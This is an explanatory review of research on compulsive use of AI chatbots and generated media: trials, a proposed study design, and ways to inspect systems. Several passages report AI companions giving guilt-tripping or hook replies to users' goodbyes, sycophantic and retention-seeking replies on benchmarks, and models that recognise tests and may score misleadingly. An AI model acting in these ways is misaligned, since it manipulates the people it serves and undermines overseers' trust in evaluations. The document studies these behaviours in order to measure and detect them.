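People wish many products did not exist even though nobody uses them compulsively. In a survey described in the Becker Friedman Institute's *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 44% of people who had bought themselves luxury goods from brands such as Gucci or Rolex said they would prefer a world without those brands. Only 5% of students said the same of a maps app, which Bursztyn and colleagues used as a comparison.

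Fear of missing out may matter less for a private chatbot companion than for Instagram, because the user's friends are not there. If so, a user's wish that the companion didn't exist would be better evidence of compulsion than the same wish about Instagram. But a student who wishes a coursework chatbot didn't exist may keep using it for a social reason, because giving it up could mean falling behind classmates who still use it.

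### Effort, cues and logs

An effort test, such as counting the clicks that adolescents would make for snacks, measures how motivated people are to get more without relying on how they describe themselves. But a keen reader would also click 200 times for the last chapter of a novel, so a high result suggests compulsion only in someone who had said beforehand that they wanted to stop. The test can also miss people who continue because it is easy, such as someone who watches autoplaying clips for an hour but would refuse to make 50 clicks for more.

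Researchers need a different test for habit. They could let people use an app until they are bored with it, then see whether they still open it in the places where they usually do. If the use is habitual, being in those places should still prompt people to open the app, even though its content has temporarily lost its appeal.

Cue tests measure how people respond to seeing an icon or hearing a notification, such as how quickly they reach for the phone or how strong an urge they report. A fast response may only mean that the icon is familiar or that the message might be important. Comparing it with the response to an equally familiar icon, such as a bank app's, would help rule out familiarity. Sending notifications at random times, with no new information in them, would help separate the effect of the cue from the value of the message. Distress when a chatbot disappears is also ambiguous,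 since it may be closer to grief than to withdrawal.

Usage logs are more accurate than people's memories, but total time is a poor measure of compulsive use. Suppose Mara and her flatmate each spend three hours a day on the same app. The flatmate plans to spend that long, but Mara plans to spend only half an hour. She also closes the app and reopens it within a minute, and has deleted it four times this month. Only Mara's log shows signs of impaired control. The log doesn't record how long she planned to spend, so researchers also need to ask her. It should cover every app on the phone, because someone who leaves a chatbot for a social media feed may still have impaired control.

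No single measure covers wishes, control and harm, so a convincing study would need several of them in the same people. Each has a rival explanation that a further check can test:

| Measure | What it may indicate | Main rival explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire score | Failed control and harm | Existing distress or practical reliance | Clinical interview; repeat over time |
| Users' own accounts | What compulsive use is like | Only people with a problem write | Interview a random sample of users |
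| Demand for limits | Self-control problems | Pleasing the researchers | Offer limits without guidance |
| Lower use after payments end | Habit formation | New pastimes | Record what replaces the app |
| High price for leaving | Strong attachment | Enjoyment or fear of missing out | Ask for a price if everyone leaves |
| Wish that the product did not exist | Unwanted use | Social pressure | Ask about use that others cannot see |
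| Effort for more | Strong motivation | Enjoyment | Record the user's plan and enjoyment |
| Response to cues | Learned pull | Familiarity or a useful message | Use a familiar neutral cue |
| Use beyond the user's own plan | Impaired control | Losing track of time | Show a clock and a reminder |

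## Trials of chatbots over weeks, and the trial that would decide the question

In spring 2025, about 2,000 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks and repeatedly rated how engaging it was and how sad they were when the conversations ended. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues designed the trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), to test whether "wanting" and "liking" separate as people get used to an AI companion. It is the most direct test so far of Persistence, the premise that a strong response turns into a pull that outlasts enjoyment.

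### Five doses of friendliness

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. Kirk and colleagues used thousands of paired replies, one warm and personal and the other formal and distant, to train a further list of numbers called a steering vector. They then added it to the activations at one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model:

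steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

With λ (lambda) at 1, the model joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in the user's life, which the researchers call relationship-seeking behaviour. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. The other two doses were −0.5 and 0.5.

Written instructions can also make a chatbot friendlier, but users can override them. When the researchers simulated users who asked for a different manner halfway through a chat, models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. Higher doses of the vector also made the model more sycophantic, so some of the results below may be a response to flattery.

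The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the five doses. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Each conversation lasted five to ten minutes.

### What changed over the month

In the first session, people found the warm versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (λ below 0) on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19 points per session, so about half of the change came from the cold versions' higher ratings. People found the warm and cold versions about equally helpful throughout.

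Each week, participants also rated how much they agreed with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Kirk and colleagues call this separation distress and use it as their measure of "wanting". Separation distress averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warm ones, while people felt less and less that the chatbot understood them.

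Before the servers shut down, participants could spend some unpaid time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and about 44% did. Overall, people who had used a warm version were no more likely to say goodbye than those who had used a cold one, partly because many users of the coldest version also did. But people who had used a warm version reported a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points.

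The month of conversations with a warm chatbot made no measurable difference to emotional or social health. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

Engagement ratings, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate friendliness dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1. This resembles the bell-shaped responses in peak shift more than the responses that keep rising with brightness or loudness. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 existing models and found that the typical one released in 2025 behaved like their model at a dose of 0.28. If that estimate is right, companies had fairly little room left to make chatbots more appealing by making them friendlier, though they could still change other things.

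Memory had no effect on how engaging or likeable people found the chatbot, or on their health. It made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend, by 3 points. Participants noticed the memory, rating it 84 out of 100 when it was present and 33 when it was absent. This counts modestly against Reach, the premise about fitting content to one person, but a chatbot can remember facts about a user, such as a sister's name, without learning from the user's responses which replies keep them talking.

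### The 23% who "wanted" more and liked less

To look beyond averages, Kirk and colleagues estimated two trends for each person, one in how likeable and engaging they found the chatbot and one in their sadness. They sorted people by whether each trend went up or down:

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Sadness fell | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% match the pattern that incentive sensitisation predicts. The pattern was more common with warm versions, and the researchers estimate one extra case for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one. Together with the odds ratio they report, this implies that about 25% of people with warm versions and 21% with cold ones showed the pattern. They estimate one extra case for every 11 people who discussed personal topics with a warm chatbot instead of politics with a cold one.

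Sadness rose in 68.2% of participants and liking fell in 41.1%. If the two trends were unrelated, both would occur in 28% of people (0.682 × 0.411). The observed share was 23%, so liking and sadness tended to move together. The sorting also used only the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking slipped by half a point counts the same as someone who came to dislike the chatbot. If nobody's feelings had changed and the ratings had fluctuated at random, about a quarter of people would have fallen into each of the four combinations of trends.

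The difference between warm and cold versions is better evidence, because random fluctuation affects both. But liking fell on average for the warm versions and rose for the cold ones, which alone would put more users of warm versions in the right-hand column, even if the dose had no effect on whose sadness rose. The evidence is also statistically weak, because the researchers tested only for an increase and got a p-value of 0.025, which corresponds to 0.05 in the usual two-sided test.

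Sadness is a doubtful measure of "wanting" in any case. It rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and people can be sad when a holiday ends without feeling compelled to travel. In incentive-sensitisation theory, "wanting" appears as effort and responses to cues, which the researchers did not measure. They also could not observe overuse, because they set the schedule and paid participants to keep to it, so anyone who wanted to talk for longer could not.

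The comparison with a deliberately cold chatbot also makes the results harder to apply to real products, since few people choose between a warm companion and a curt one. The trial supports one part of Persistence, that attachment can grow while enjoyment fades, but it is not evidence that anyone lost control of their use.

### Trials that let use vary

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers gave participants more freedom, asking for at least five minutes of use a day but letting them continue for longer. They assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or an expressive, "engaging" voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

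Few people used this freedom. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day and hardly changed over the four weeks, though one participant averaged almost 28 minutes. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, while those using text averaged 4.4, less than the researchers had asked for.

Heavier users ended the trial lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, with higher scores for problematic use. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to longer conversations. The voice results are more relevant to Pressure, the premise about training on user response. The engaging voice lengthened conversations, but its users scored lower on dependence and problematic use than text users who talked for the same length of time. A feature can therefore raise use without making it more problematic. Adjusting for time may bias this comparison, though,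 because the voice itself affected how long people talked.

The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the overall fall in loneliness could have come from the season or from taking part. Participants' scores for problematic use also started near the minimum, so the trial provides little evidence about compulsive users.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead took AI away from people who already used it. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services for either two weeks or a single day. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations and led people to meet more others in person. The researchers had planned the trial to detect an effect three times as large, so the size of this one is uncertain.

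Two weeks after access returned, the people who had taken the longer break reported using AI less than the others. Logs from the 326 people who shared them showed no clear difference between the groups. Neither result suggests the surge of use that a strong, lasting "want" might produce after a break. In the two-week group, 81% of those who finished the study had kept to the ban. But Zhao and colleagues paid them $80 to do so, and admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which would have excluded many of the people least able to stop.

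*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) looked at voluntary use after a trial had ended. For three weeks, 183 people spent ten minutes a day either talking to Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. The study found no overall effect on social health or loneliness. Four weeks later, the researchers asked whether participants had kept using the chatbot or playing the games. They had predicted that the chatbot would be no more habit-forming than the games. With 65 answers from each group, the comparison can reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more. The question is a good one, but answering it needs a much larger trial.

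### Where the trials disagree

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt less understood as the weeks passed. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite. The researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Over 12 conversations about personal problems, people felt increasingly understood by both the sycophantic and the neutral chatbot, though neither retained earlier conversations. The topics may explain the difference, since half of the British participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues talked about politics. The two trials also used different models and questions. It is too early to conclude that the appeal of chatbots generally fades.

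People with the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their real social contacts than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they did not spend less time with others. The chatbot seems to have changed the standard by which people judged their friends, whereas Zhao and colleagues found a change in how many people their participants met. In a separate experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three styles, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. A company that trained its chatbot on such choices would make it more sycophantic, as Pressure predicts.

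The trials' results are more consistent about memory. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version had a memory of earlier conversations, another had a profile from a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user. People felt closer to the chatbot each day, whichever version they had. The study, from Google DeepMind, was designed to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones. The chatbot with memory did lead people to disclose more facts about themselves as the days went on.

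Whether a chatbot can outdo human company falls under Exaggeration. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a two-week trial in which 296 new students at the university texted a random fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote a one-sentence diary. Only texting a person reduced loneliness. The trial compared how much each activity helped students, not how strongly it attracted them, so a chatbot that relieves loneliness no better than a diary could still be harder to stop using.

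Other evidence is more favourable to chatbots. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a six-week study in which a wellness companion app improved students' wellbeing compared with that of students who did not get it. The evidence over longer periods is observational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters, for an average of 12 months. It links sustained companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower wellbeing. Only 439 of the 1,182 users answered the second survey, and users chose how much to chat.

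The randomised trials differ most in what they compared and how much freedom they gave:

| Trial | People | Length | Comparison | Free use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Five degrees of friendliness | No |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Text and two voices; three kinds of topic | Beyond 5 minutes a day |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks | Three styles of reply, or no AI | No |
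| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | 5 days | Memory, profile or neither | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 2 weeks | No AI for 14 days or for one | Before and after the break |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | Companion chatbot or word games | After the trial |

None of these trials included a ranked feed or trained a chatbot on its users' engagement, so they cannot show whether generating content has any effect beyond that of a feed, or whether the training objective matters.

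### Six versions of one app

A trial that could settle these questions would give each person one of six versions of a short-video app. Each version would combine one of three sources of content with one of two training objectives.

In the ranked-feed versions, a program selects from a large catalogue of human-made videos. In the generic versions, the same program selects from an equally large catalogue of AI-made videos, none of them made for a particular user. In the per-user versions, the generator makes each clip for the person watching and adjusts it to their earlier responses. Comparing the ranked-feed and generic versions shows whether AI-made videos are more or less gripping than human-made ones, and comparing the generic and per-user versions isolates the effect of making clips for one person.

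Half of the versions would learn to increase minutes watched and return visits. The other half would learn to increase the value people report later, for example when asked the next day whether their time was well spent. Since that answer arrives only once a day, the researchers would first train a model on a separate group of people to predict it from the clips they watched. The first half would also need a prediction model trained on the same number of people. Otherwise one objective might produce better results only because it had more data.

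Everything else must match, including clip length, autoplay, notifications and the pause between clips. If generated clips took three seconds to load and catalogue clips loaded instantly, the delay could hide an advantage of generation. The catalogue feed must also be good, because beating a weak one would be little evidence that generated clips could beat TikTok or Instagram. The researchers would therefore need a large platform's catalogue and ranking system, or something close to them.

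### Sixteen weeks

For the first eight weeks, participants would use the app as much or as little as they liked. The researchers would pay them for answering surveys, not for watching. They would also log the use of all apps on participants' phones to see whether time on the new app replaced sleep, time with friends or time on another feed.

The researchers would then close the app for four weeks to three quarters of each group, chosen at random. The other quarter would lose it for only one day, as in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, to show how use would have developed without a long break. The app would return for the last four weeks, at first without any reminders. Later, the researchers would send a few notifications at random times to see whether these alone brought people back.

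The trial needs three main outcomes, which the researchers should fix in advance:

- **Unplanned use.** Every Sunday, participants state how long they want to spend on the app in the coming week. The outcome is the time they spend beyond that.
- **"Wanting" and "liking".** In weeks 1, 8 and 13, participants press a button to unlock more clips, at a rising price in presses, and rate their enjoyment.
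- **Compulsive use.** Clinicians who don't know which version a person had interview everyone with a raised questionnaire score and a random sample of the rest.

People who stop using the app must stay in the study. If bored users left and enthralled ones remained, every version would look gripping by week eight. Dropout can also differ between groups, as in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, where 14% of one group and 26% of the other did not complete the final survey.

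### How many people

The trial needs about 1,570 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two versions. This number comes from the same formula as the number of clips needed to test faster cutting on Mara.

A rare harm takes more people. If 1% of users become compulsive with one version and 2% with another, the number per version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

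Even then, the researchers would expect only 23 cases with one version and 46 with the other. This calculation also assumes that they identify every case correctly. Errors from the questionnaire described earlier would shrink the measured difference to 0.75 percentage points, which would take about 16,000 people per version to detect. The interviews are expensive, but cheaper than recruiting seven times as many people.

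Another part of the "digital heroin" argument is that an engagement objective is especially powerful when combined with per-user generation. To test this, researchers must compare the objective's effect in the per-user versions with its effect in the ranked feeds. Both estimates have random error, so the comparison requires twice as many participants.

| What the trial should detect | People per version | All six versions |
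|---|---|---|
| A difference of 0.1 standard deviations | 1,570 | 9,420 |
| A rise in confirmed harm from 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 13,800 |
| An extra effect of 0.1 from combining the objective with per-user generation | 3,140 | 18,840 |
| The same rise in harm by questionnaire alone | 16,000 | 96,000 |

A trial with 3,140 people per version would cover the first three. If a fifth of participants dropped out, the researchers would have to recruit about 23,600 people in total. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the MIT and OpenAI trial paid each person $100. At that rate, paying participants would cost about $2.4 million, although the researchers might have to pay more for a sixteen-week trial.

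Video generation could cost far more. If people with the per-user versions watched half an hour a day for eight weeks, the system would have to make over 30 million twenty-second clips. Illustrated stories would be cheaper, but the result would then apply to stories rather than video.

### Results that would confirm or refute each premise

The six versions do not test Exaggeration, because none of them includes a natural stimulus. A short session before the trial could test it. Participants would press a button to get more time with either generated clips of a comedian or a real comedian on a video call, and both options would require the same wait and the same effort.

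| Premise | Comparison | Result in favour | Result against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration | Generated comedian and live one | People work harder for the generated one | They work at least as hard for the live one |
| Reach | Per-user version and ranked feed with the same objective | People work harder for per-user clips, by 0.1 or more | The trial rules out an advantage of 0.1 |
| Persistence | The same people in weeks 1, 8 and 13 | Effort holds or grows while enjoyment does not, and the pull survives the break | Effort fades, or grows only as much as enjoyment |
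| Pressure | Engagement and later-value objectives | More unplanned and compulsive use with engagement | The trial rules out a meaningful increase in either |

To count against a premise, a result has to rule out an effect of a given size, not just fail to find one. With 3,140 people per version, the margin of error on a difference is about 0.05 standard deviations either way, so a measured difference of zero would rule out an advantage of 0.1 standard deviations. None of the existing trials could do that.

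The results for Persistence should include both the average and the share of people who fit the pattern. To avoid the problem with the 23%, the researchers should decide in advance how large a change must be to count, and check whether the same people still show the pattern after the break.

If the per-user version and the ranked feed produced equally high rates of compulsive use, the likely cause would be a feature they share, such as autoplay or unpredictable rewards. Rules aimed only at generated content would not address that cause. If per-user generation increased both effort and enjoyment, and people later judged the time well spent, Reach would be true, but the product might simply be good. A result in favour of Pressure would show the effect of an engagement objective, but not how many companies use one.

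### Stopping rules and ethical limits

Participants should be able to leave at any time without losing payment for surveys they have already completed. A clinician should call anyone who uses the app for more than four hours a day on three consecutive days, or who reports severe distress or lost sleep. If the clinician finds compulsive use with harm, the researchers should end that person's access and count the case as an outcome.

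An independent board should also compare the versions while the trial is running. If it checked four times and stopped whenever p < 0.05, it would raise a false alarm in about 13% of trials with no real difference. A stricter threshold at each early check, such as p < 0.001, avoids this. With that threshold, halfway through recruitment for a trial with 2,300 people per version, the board would close a version with about 35 confirmed cases if the comparison version had 12. A board might reasonably accept more false alarms to act sooner, and it should pause a version immediately after a suicide attempt that may be connected with the app.

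These safeguards limit what researchers can learn from the trial. Ending someone's access early prevents the most severe cases from developing. The researchers would also have to exclude children, and probably adults with a gambling disorder or in a mental health crisis. Khraishi and colleagues worry most about adolescents, so a reassuring result in healthy adults would not address their main concern.

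The engagement versions should pursue only the targets that ordinary companies use, such as minutes of use and return visits. Training a system to produce signs of lost control in users would be unethical, even if the results were informative. Even training on ordinary targets needs a pilot. When Akbulut and colleagues piloted their chatbots with 119 people, the model escalated the emotional content of some conversations, and they rewrote its instructions before the main study.

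Informed consent could affect the results, because people who know that a study is about compulsive use may watch their own use more closely. Participants are still entitled to know the risk, so the researchers could describe the possible harms to everyone, conceal who has which version, and explain the rest afterwards.

A platform could run part of the trial with less risk by moving a random half of the existing users of an engagement-trained feed to one trained on later value. Nobody would then get a more gripping product than before. Chai Research and Kuaishou have already compared versions of their systems on live users, but they measured engagement and revenue. None of the trials described here combined such a comparison with measures of what users wanted and whether they could stop. A company may have done so on its own users without publishing the result.

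## Detecting the optimisation in the system itself

A trial like the one described above takes months, and a company may have changed its product before the results arrive. An inspector can instead examine the system using the company's records, conversations with the chatbot, or data that users share. Heavy use and a training target called "engagement" would prove little, since a good language course could have both.

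There is stronger evidence of optimisation for compulsive use when a developer repeatedly keeps changes that increase use but make users less likely to endorse that use later. People endorse their use if, on reflection and away from the app, they judge that the time was well spent and would choose to spend it that way again. A product can pass this test however much people use it. For example, a recipe app passes if a better search function doubles the time people spend on it and they are still glad of it a week later.

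A company fails when it keeps bad changes launch after launch, either because managers want the extra minutes of use or because nobody asks users about the changes afterwards. A single bad launch, such as OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, is not enough for a company to fail.

To show compulsive use, an inspector also needs evidence of impaired control and harm, from clinical interviews or self-control experiments. The test can also miss a problem, because someone who depends on a flattering chatbot may approve of all the time they spend with it.

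### An average that hides the difference

Suppose the company behind Mara's app tries two changes. One removes dull clips. The other shows a teaser for the next clip whenever someone tries to close the app. The company assigns users at random to the old version or to one of the changes, and asks them a week later whether they endorse the time they spent. It reports the results separately for the tenth of users who had used the app most before the experiment:

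| | Old version | Fewer dull clips | Teaser on closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes a day, all users | 30 | 33 | 33 |
| Minutes a day, heaviest tenth | 120 | 132 | 150 |
| Minutes a day, everyone else | 20 | 22 | 20 |
| Endorse their time, all users | 70% | 73% | 67% |
| Endorse their time, heaviest tenth | 52% | 55% | 22% |
| Endorse their time, everyone else | 72% | 75% | 72% |

Removing dull clips and adding the teaser each raise average minutes by 10%, so a company that looked only at this figure would see no reason to prefer one over the other. Removing dull clips makes the app slightly better for everyone. The teaser has no effect on nine users in ten and adds half an hour a day for the rest, most of whom wish they had spent their time differently.

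Endorsement falls by only three percentage points overall, and the company would need about 3,800 answers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that. Among the heaviest users it falls by 30 points, and about 37 answers per version would be enough. But the company must sort people by their use before the experiment. If it sorted them by use during the experiment, the teaser could push new people into the heaviest tenth, and the groups would no longer be comparable.

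Endorsement is an imperfect measure. The people who feel worst about their use may ignore the survey, and others may say they regret watching videos because they think they ought to. The company could pay a random sample of users to answer. It could also check the answers against behaviour, such as whether people choose to limit their own use.

### With the company's records

An inspector with full access could test the reward model, the program that scores replies during training. This is more informative than checking the name of the training objective, which may reveal little. The thumbs-up signal in the GPT-4o update, for example, sounded harmless. The inspector could write 1,000 messages in which a user says it is time to sleep, and pair each with two replies. One reply says good night, and the other says good night and adds that the chatbot has a secret to share. If the reward model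 scores the second reply higher in 800 cases, training on those scores will tend to produce such hooks, even if nobody at the company asked for them.

This method covers only the tactics the inspector thinks of. The finished product may also behave differently from what one reward model suggests, because companies combine several training signals and then add written instructions.

Launch criteria list the figures that a change must improve and the figures that can block it. A company may not follow its written criteria, so the record of past experiments is more valuable. Suppose 60 changes raised minutes and lowered endorsement, and 60 others did the reverse. If the company launched 50 of the first group and only 5 of the second, it evidently values minutes more than endorsement, regardless of its written criteria.

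Some harm is too gradual for tests of individual changes to detect. If each of 50 changes in a year raises minutes of use by 0.5% and lowers endorsement by 0.2 points, use rises by 28% over the year and endorsement falls by 10 points. Detecting a fall of 0.2 points would take more than 800,000 answers per version, so every change would look harmless. The company can detect the total fall with a long-term holdout group, a small, random share of users who stay on the old version all year and are then compared with everyone else. About 350 answers from each group would reveal a fall of 10 points.

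A holdout shows the combined effect of the changes but not which of them caused the harm. As in the trial, the survey also has to include people who have stopped using the app.

Averages can hide the worst effects in any of these records, as they did in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. Inspectors should therefore ask for results broken down by earlier use, age and hour of the night, with separate results for people who deleted the app and later returned.

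Even with full access, an inspector depends on what the company chose to measure and record. If the company never asked about endorsement, it has no data that could show a decline, and the inspector will have to collect some. Staff who expect an inspection may also stop writing down their doubts. The inspector can rely less on the company's choices by picking experiments at random from the system's own log and repeating the analysis from the raw data.

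### With queries alone

An outsider who can only talk to a chatbot can still test how it treats different people by using pairs of simulated users that differ in one trait. For example, both users might ask for help with a story at 10:30 pm. One says they usually stop at 11, and the other says they mean to stop at 11 but never manage it. The researcher runs several hundred pairs and counts, for each type of user, how often the chatbot adds a cliffhanger, asks another question or suggests a new scene after 11.

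A difference between the replies may come from the extra words in one script. Adding pairs of scripts that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as a preference for tea or coffee, shows how much such details change the replies. The researcher should also count specific behaviours rather than measure the length of replies, because a user who mentions poor self-control may get longer replies that contain good advice.

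Three further tests deal with stopping:

- The simulated user says goodbye, and the researcher records whether the chatbot accepts it.
- The user asks for a reminder at eleven, and the researcher checks whether the chatbot gives one and then lets the user go.
- The user asks not to receive any messages the next day.

Repeating the sessions over several weeks would show whether a chatbot with memory becomes harder to leave as it stores more about the user.

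Simulated users can be unrealistic. People with poor self-control rarely say so directly, and a scripted program has no urge to continue. The tests therefore show how a system responds to certain signals, but not whether its responses would make a person's use compulsive. Basing the scripts on real conversations, with the users' consent, would make the signals more realistic, but researchers would still have to test the same replies on people to measure their effect.

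### Apps that resist a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, took both of these steps. They first tested six companion apps with simulated users. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, after which the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They collected 200 replies per app, and two people judged whether each was manipulative:

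| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Across the five apps other than Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, the rate of manipulative replies was 37.4%. The judges counted guilt appeals, hints of something the user would miss, and role-played restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm. The largest category, about a third of the manipulative replies, suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Friends say this too, and without this category the rate would be about 25%.

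These replies need not come from training on engagement. Users write many of the characters on Character.ai, and a character written as a jealous lover may cling because the role calls for it. A system with an engagement objective can also do fairly well on this test. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, although two years earlier its developer had openly trained chatbots to prolong conversations.

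The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 people. Each participant talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. People who got the neutral reply stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. Those told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. All five tactics increased how long people stayed and how many messages and words they sent.

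Enjoyment did not explain the increase. Curiosity explained part of it for the "one more thing" reply, and anger led people to write more without staying longer. Of 250 people who had replied to a manipulative message, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. De Freitas and colleagues report that such messages made people more inclined to abandon the app, so a tactic that prolongs conversations may eventually lose the company users.

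This result comes close to the endorsement test because use rose without a matching rise in enjoyment. But the researchers told everyone to say goodbye after 15 minutes, so some people may not have wanted to leave, and nobody asked them a week later whether they endorsed the extra time. An extra 82 seconds in a single session is also far from compulsive use.

People only sometimes say goodbye before they leave a chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues found a farewell in about 12% of real conversations in two sets from companion chatbots, and in 23% of those with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. People said goodbye more often in long conversations, but many just close the app, and a tester who only says goodbye would miss the notification that brings those users back.

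### Benchmarks and system cards

A benchmark gives many models the same prompts and scores their replies. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models released in 2024 or earlier, using 660 prompts written to provoke six kinds of manipulative behaviour. Other language models judged the replies and found manipulation in 48% of them. The rate was 77% for "user retention", which covers attempts to build a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is. Across models, the user retention rate ranged from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

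These rates do not describe ordinary use, because the prompts were meant to provoke the behaviour. Each test was one prompt and one reply, so it could not show whether a model became clingier over time or resisted a request to stop. A friendly reply to someone who asks for friendship may also be harmless. Kran and colleagues could not systematically test the private instructions that companies add to their products. These instructions can change the results. Anthropic, for example, found that its instructions on claude.ai improved some of Claude Mythos 5.1's safety results.

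Results also go out of date, because a benchmark score applies to only one version of a model. In DarkBench, GPT-4o gave sycophantic replies to only 16% of the prompts designed to provoke them. The benchmark appeared in March 2025, a month before OpenAI released an update that made the model more flattering. Testers therefore need to repeat the test after each update.

INTIMA, a 2025 benchmark from researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, covers companionship more directly. Its 368 prompts are based on what users say about chatbot companions. In all the models tested, replies that encouraged companionship were much more common than those that maintained a boundary. Like DarkBench, INTIMA measures what models write, not what happens to the people who read it.

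Companies also publish test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test of emotional reliance, which checks whether replies break the company's rules on unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, compliance rose from 50% to 97% with an update that month.

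A newer version of the test uses simulated users in long conversations with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, reports that 96.1% of messages from GPT-5.6 Sol followed the rules on emotional reliance, compared with 98.9% for the previous model. The share of violations rose from 1.1% to 3.9%, although OpenAI did not find this difference statistically significant. If violations occurred independently, the chance of at least one violation in a 20-reply conversation would be 20% with the previous model and 55% with the new one. Ordinary conversations should have far fewer violations, because OpenAI built the test from difficult cases.

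OpenAI also tested the new model on live users and saw no increase in undesirable replies about emotional reliance. It said it would investigate why the simulated and live results differed. The live result may be more realistic, but outsiders cannot check it without the data.

The next month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of emotional reliance among users under 18. OpenAI ran the test with its protections for minors switched on, so the result depends on the company correctly identifying a user's age.

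These scores all measure compliance with the company's own rules. A chatbot could follow every rule on dependence and still end each reply with a question that keeps a tired user awake. None of the scores measures whether people use the product more than they would later approve of.

### Systems that recognise a test

A system that behaves better when it recognises a test will get a misleading score. The Astra system card has some evidence of how often models recognise tests in coding, though not in companionship. OpenAI simulated more than 50,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra's written reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 8.83% of the runs, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

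Recognising a test does not always change behaviour. OpenAI found that the smaller GPT-6 Sol had 36% fewer serious problems than its predecessor on the same tasks. When OpenAI left out every task in which any of the models showed signs of recognising a test, the figure was 37%. But this check relies on the models' written reasoning, and a model might recognise a test without writing anything about it.

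Simulated companionship could be easier to recognise as a test than simulated coding if every test user sends neat messages and says goodbye after exactly four exchanges. Testers can vary the scripts, add typing errors and long pauses, and create accounts with a history of ordinary use. They can also compare the results with logs from real users. A large difference would suggest that the test is unrealistic or that the system responds differently to test users.

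### With public data

When a company refuses access, users can donate their logs. People in the EU have a legal right to a copy of their personal data, and many chatbots let users download their conversations. Researchers could find every goodbye in these logs and compare how long people stayed after a plain reply and after a hook. Because a chatbot's replies vary, the same person will sometimes get one kind and sometimes the other. Comparing goodbyes from the same person would control for many differences between people, although the mood of the conversation could still influence both the reply and the decision to stay.

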